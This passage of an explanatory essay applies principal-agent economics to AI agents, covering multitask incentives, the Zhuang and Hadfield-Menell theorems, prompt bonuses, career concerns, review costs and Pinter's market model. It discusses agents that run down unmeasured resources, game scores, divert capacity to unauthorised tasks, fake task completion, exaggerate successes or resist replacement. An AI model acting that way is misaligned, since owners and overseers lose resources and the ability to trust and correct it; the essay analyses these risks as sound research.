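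|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, request to do both | 4 hours | 4 hours | 40.0 |
| Bonus of 2 per research hour | 10 hours | 0 hours | 31.6 |
| Program with 8 hours of computing, scored on research | 8 hours | 0 hours | 28.3 |

The bonus gets the analyst to work two more hours but makes the client worse off, even before counting the cost of the bonus. This is why Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of part of the work. They offer this as an explanation for why firms use bonuses less than simpler theories predict.

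The program in the bottom row never gets tired, but it also neglects the checks, because an hour of computing spent on checking can't be spent on research. The neglect therefore survives the replacement test. The analyst's attention is scarce because the analyst dislikes work, but any limit shared between checking and research would also lead to neglect.

Self-interest makes more difference to the remedy. If the employer drops the bonus, the analyst still comes to work and has no reason to refuse a request to do both tasks. A program trained only on the research score has nothing to guide it without that score. Scaling down the score doesn't help either, because a program that maximises one-tenth of the score makes the same choices as one that maximises all of it. A language model is closer to the analyst, because its developer has usually trained it to follow requests, so its user can ask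 for both tasks without setting a numerical target.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating jobs by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The recommendation doesn't depend on self-interest. An owner could give one program four hours of computing for research and a second program four hours for checking, and not let either borrow from the other, so the client would get the full 40. But the owner has to know roughly how much checking is worth, and the second program needs an aim of its own, which brings back the problem of measuring the checks.

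### When an agent can use up what nobody measures

The analyst can neglect a task only until the hours spent on it reach zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent that can also use up something the principal already has. The principal cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the agent can eventually gain more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, or floor. The agent maximizes its objective, has no private payoff or dislike of effort, and has no connection to what the principal wants except through that objective.

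By their first theorem, if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise its score.

Under the second theorem, for any level of value, however low, optimisation will eventually leave the principal below it if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This is guaranteed exactly when, for every level of value, the possible states that give the principal at least that much form a compact set. Roughly, this means the agent can't keep increasing one attribute forever at the expense of another while the principal stays above that level.

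To see how this works, suppose an agent runs a fund whose owner cares about recorded profit $A$ and a safety margin $B$, and values them at $A + B$. The agent's objective mentions only profit. Each extra unit of profit uses up more of the safety margin than the one before, so that $B$ can be at most $10 - A^2/10$. A negative margin means debts that the owner will have to cover. As the agent raises profit from zero, the owner's position changes like this:

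| Recorded profit ($A$) | Safety margin ($B$) | Value to owner ($A+B$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

At first the agent makes the owner better off, so an owner who judged it on early results would be pleased. Beyond a profit of 5, each further gain leaves the owner worse off. The final result depends on how far into debt the fund can go. If it can't go into debt, the agent stops at a profit of 10 and the owner is back where they started. If it can run up debts of 80, the owner ends at −50.

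The loss would disappear if each extra unit of profit always reduced safety by exactly one unit. The constraint would then be $A + B = 10$, and the owner would have 10 whatever the agent did. This case does not meet the theorem's condition, because profit can rise without limit and always make up for the lost safety.

A human manager with a bonus for recorded profit might also run down the safety margin. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of workers who are paid by output and wear out shared machines. But a human who dislikes long hours will stop at some point, as the analyst with a bonus of 2 did at ten hours, although every extra hour would have earned more. An agent without that dislike continues until it reaches a physical or legal limit. So the human's self-interest contributes to the neglect but also limits it.

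The theorem describes an agent that optimises completely, and real AI agents don't. In the experiments with targets, some refused to break rules even when the target rewarded it. The theorem also requires very low floors, but an agent without permission to borrow can't run up debts of 80. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend keeping unmentioned attributes close to their present levels, or letting the principal change the objective as conditions change. In the example, an owner who reviewed the fund at a profit of 5 and then added the safety margin to the objective would keep the 12.5.

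### Bonuses for a program

A bonus changes a person's behaviour because the person wants money. The obvious equivalent for a language model is to promise it a reward in the prompt. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested such wording as part of an experiment with two models, 60 tasks and 240 runs. The wording had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded, though an experiment of this size could miss a small effect.

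More resources, such as a stronger model or more time to think, did help. On the hardest group of tasks, they raised the success rate from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. Su describes such resources as a form of compensation. But they increase the ability to solve problems, so the result doesn't require the model to want them.

The price was also high. Suppose an ordinary attempt costs $1 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the owner can recognise a failure and try again, each success costs an average of $1.67, compared with $4.80 for the expensive attempt. The expensive attempt gives more successes per dollar only if the ordinary one succeeds less than about 21 percent of the time. The expensive attempt could still be worth buying when a failure does lasting harm.

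In Su's theory, an incentive has an effect only if it enters the agent's decision. A bonus the agent can't spend is only an accounting entry. Su's scheme reduced the rate of gaming from 33.3 to 11.5 percent in a simulation whose agents were programmed to respond to pay and future prospects. The result shows how the scheme would work if real models had such interests, but it isn't evidence that they do.

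### Putting the manager's own money in the fund

Clients often like managers to invest in the funds they run. Khorana, Servaes and Wedge (2007), in *Portfolio Manager Ownership and Fund Performance*, found that about half of American mutual fund managers had money in their own funds, mostly in modest amounts. Funds whose managers owned more did better afterwards, with risk-adjusted returns about 0.03 percentage points higher for each extra 0.01 percent of the fund the manager owned. Ma and Tang (2019), in *Portfolio Manager Ownership and Mutual Fund Risk Taking*, found that managers with larger stakes took less risk.

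These results fit the idea that a stake makes managers more careful, but managers may also buy funds they expect to do well, in which case the stake would predict performance without causing it. A stake doesn't correct mistaken beliefs, as the Canadian advisers showed by losing their own money in the same kinds of funds as their clients.

When a stake works, it works because the manager already cares about things the client hasn't measured. A manager with most of their savings in the fund will worry about a crash even if the fund's record doesn't include one. The client doesn't have to specify a penalty for crashes, because the manager is already afraid of becoming poor. Ownership plays a similar role in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, where an agent who owns a machine has reason to maintain it even if nobody can measure its condition.

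An AI agent has no savings to lose, and putting money in its account wouldn't help unless the agent had some use for the money. A developer could instead train the agent on the client's final wealth, with heavy penalties for large losses. That might work well, but the developer would have to specify what a human investor already cares about, so it amounts to writing a better score.

However, the company that supplies the agent can hold a stake. If it had to bear a fixed share of clients' losses, it would have more reason to look for risks that the agent's score leaves out. This incentive depends on the company's self-interest, and the company could undo it by offsetting its exposure with other trades, as a human manager could.

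### Careers and punishment

A good reputation is valuable to a manager because it brings future work. A language model may have no memory of its last job, and thousands of copies can run at once, so a single copy has no career that a good reputation could help. The developer does depend on its reputation, because customers can leave if the model serves them badly.

Su proposes giving a long-lived agent something like a career, in which it keeps its memory and identity and its record determines how much computing and authority it receives later. In Su's model, an agent works hard today only if it gives enough weight to the future, and continuity increases that weight. Good records could be useful even if an agent cared nothing for its future, because the owner could use them to decide which agents to trust with important work.

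But an agent that did care about its future might exaggerate its successes or resist replacement to protect it. A developer who relied on career concerns would therefore be encouraging self-preservation, the goal that worries researchers in shutdown tests. Su says that such a scheme must limit incentives for self-preservation.

Punishment raises a similar problem, since the simulations by Lynch and colleagues suggest that a threat to a model can provoke misconduct. Developers do penalize models with low scores in training, but this is closer to changing a person's habits than to frightening them, because the model doesn't have to dread anything. These penalties also come before the agent starts work, so they can't deter misconduct that nobody thought to train against.

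An agent may also break a rule because no one has told it about the rule. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an AI agent doesn't know an organisation's standards of conduct unless someone provides them, and may struggle to balance them against its other instructions. Employees pick up many of these standards from colleagues. Writing them down for the agent is a first step that takes little effort, and it would help even if the agent had no reason to fear punishment.

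Legal penalties can still deter the people and companies responsible for an agent, if a court can tell who they are. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes an agent's owner, who runs it and can switch it off, from its principal, on whose behalf it acts. For example, a bank's customer might withdraw an agent's permission to trade while the software company that owns it keeps it running. Kolt argues that liability needs new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make agents' activities visible.

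Human review works whether or not the agent has interests. Darapaneni and colleagues model how much of it to buy. Let $a$ be the share of actions that nobody reviews, $c$ the cost of a review, and $h$ the expected harm from an unreviewed action. Errors can spread through other unreviewed actions, at a rate $k$. The average cost per action is then

$$c(1-a) + ha(1+ka)$$

and when $h$ is below $c$, the cheapest choice is $a = (c-h)/(2kh)$, or full autonomy if this exceeds 1. With $k = 1.5$, an owner should review about 22 percent of actions if the harm is 30 percent of the cost of a review, and about 92 percent if it is 80 percent. Once the expected harm exceeds the cost, the owner should review everything. Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated these parameters, and the formula assumes that a reviewer always catches the error.

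### Can market competition restrain misaligned agents?

Competition might solve the problem of badly behaved agents, because firms that use them waste money. Pinter examined part of this idea in November 2026, using the model in which an AI agent divides computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task.

In that model, falling wages limit how much AI capacity agents divert. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Because the agent gives some weight to profit, it then diverts less, but workers bear part of the cost through lower wages.

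But diversion also makes a common disaster more likely, which would destroy part of everyone's output. This reduces the expected reward for useful work but leaves the agent's proxy score unchanged. With Pinter's formula for the proxy score, the agent diverts an amount

$$b = \frac{\psi}{m\,\Pi_a} - b_0$$

where $\Pi_a$ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity, and $m$ is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep after allowing for disasters. The numbers $\psi$ and $b_0$ describe how strongly the proxy score rewards diversion.

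If $\psi$ is 10, $b_0$ is 1, $\Pi_a$ is 2, and there is no risk of disaster, so that $m$ is 1, the agent diverts 4 units. If lower wages raise $\Pi_a$ to 2.5, it diverts 3. If a 40 percent chance of losing half of all output then lowers $m$ to 0.8, it diverts 4 again, because the risk offsets the discipline from prices. In the full model, the risk itself depends on how much all the agents divert, so the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

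Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence because the answers were guesses about preferences that nobody has measured. A more useful result for policy is that if every firm spends more on checking its agents, wages rise and useful AI becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. Moving a little spending from AI capacity to checking can avoid this.

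The agent in this model needs neither a salary nor a wish to survive, but its objective must give some weight to profit. An agent that maximised only its proxy score would ignore wages and prices. Competition could then work only by replacing agents, which Pinter's main model doesn't include. All its firms are identical and their agents' objectives never change, so a misaligned agent can't lose business to a better one.

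Pinter mentions two other models, one by Ely and Szentes and one by Chassang, in which selection does act on agents' objectives. Whether selection would favour aligned agents in practice depends on what buyers can see. A firm that compares agents by the tasks they appear to complete will keep one that fakes completion, as the clients in the earlier example kept the managers who sold crash insurance.
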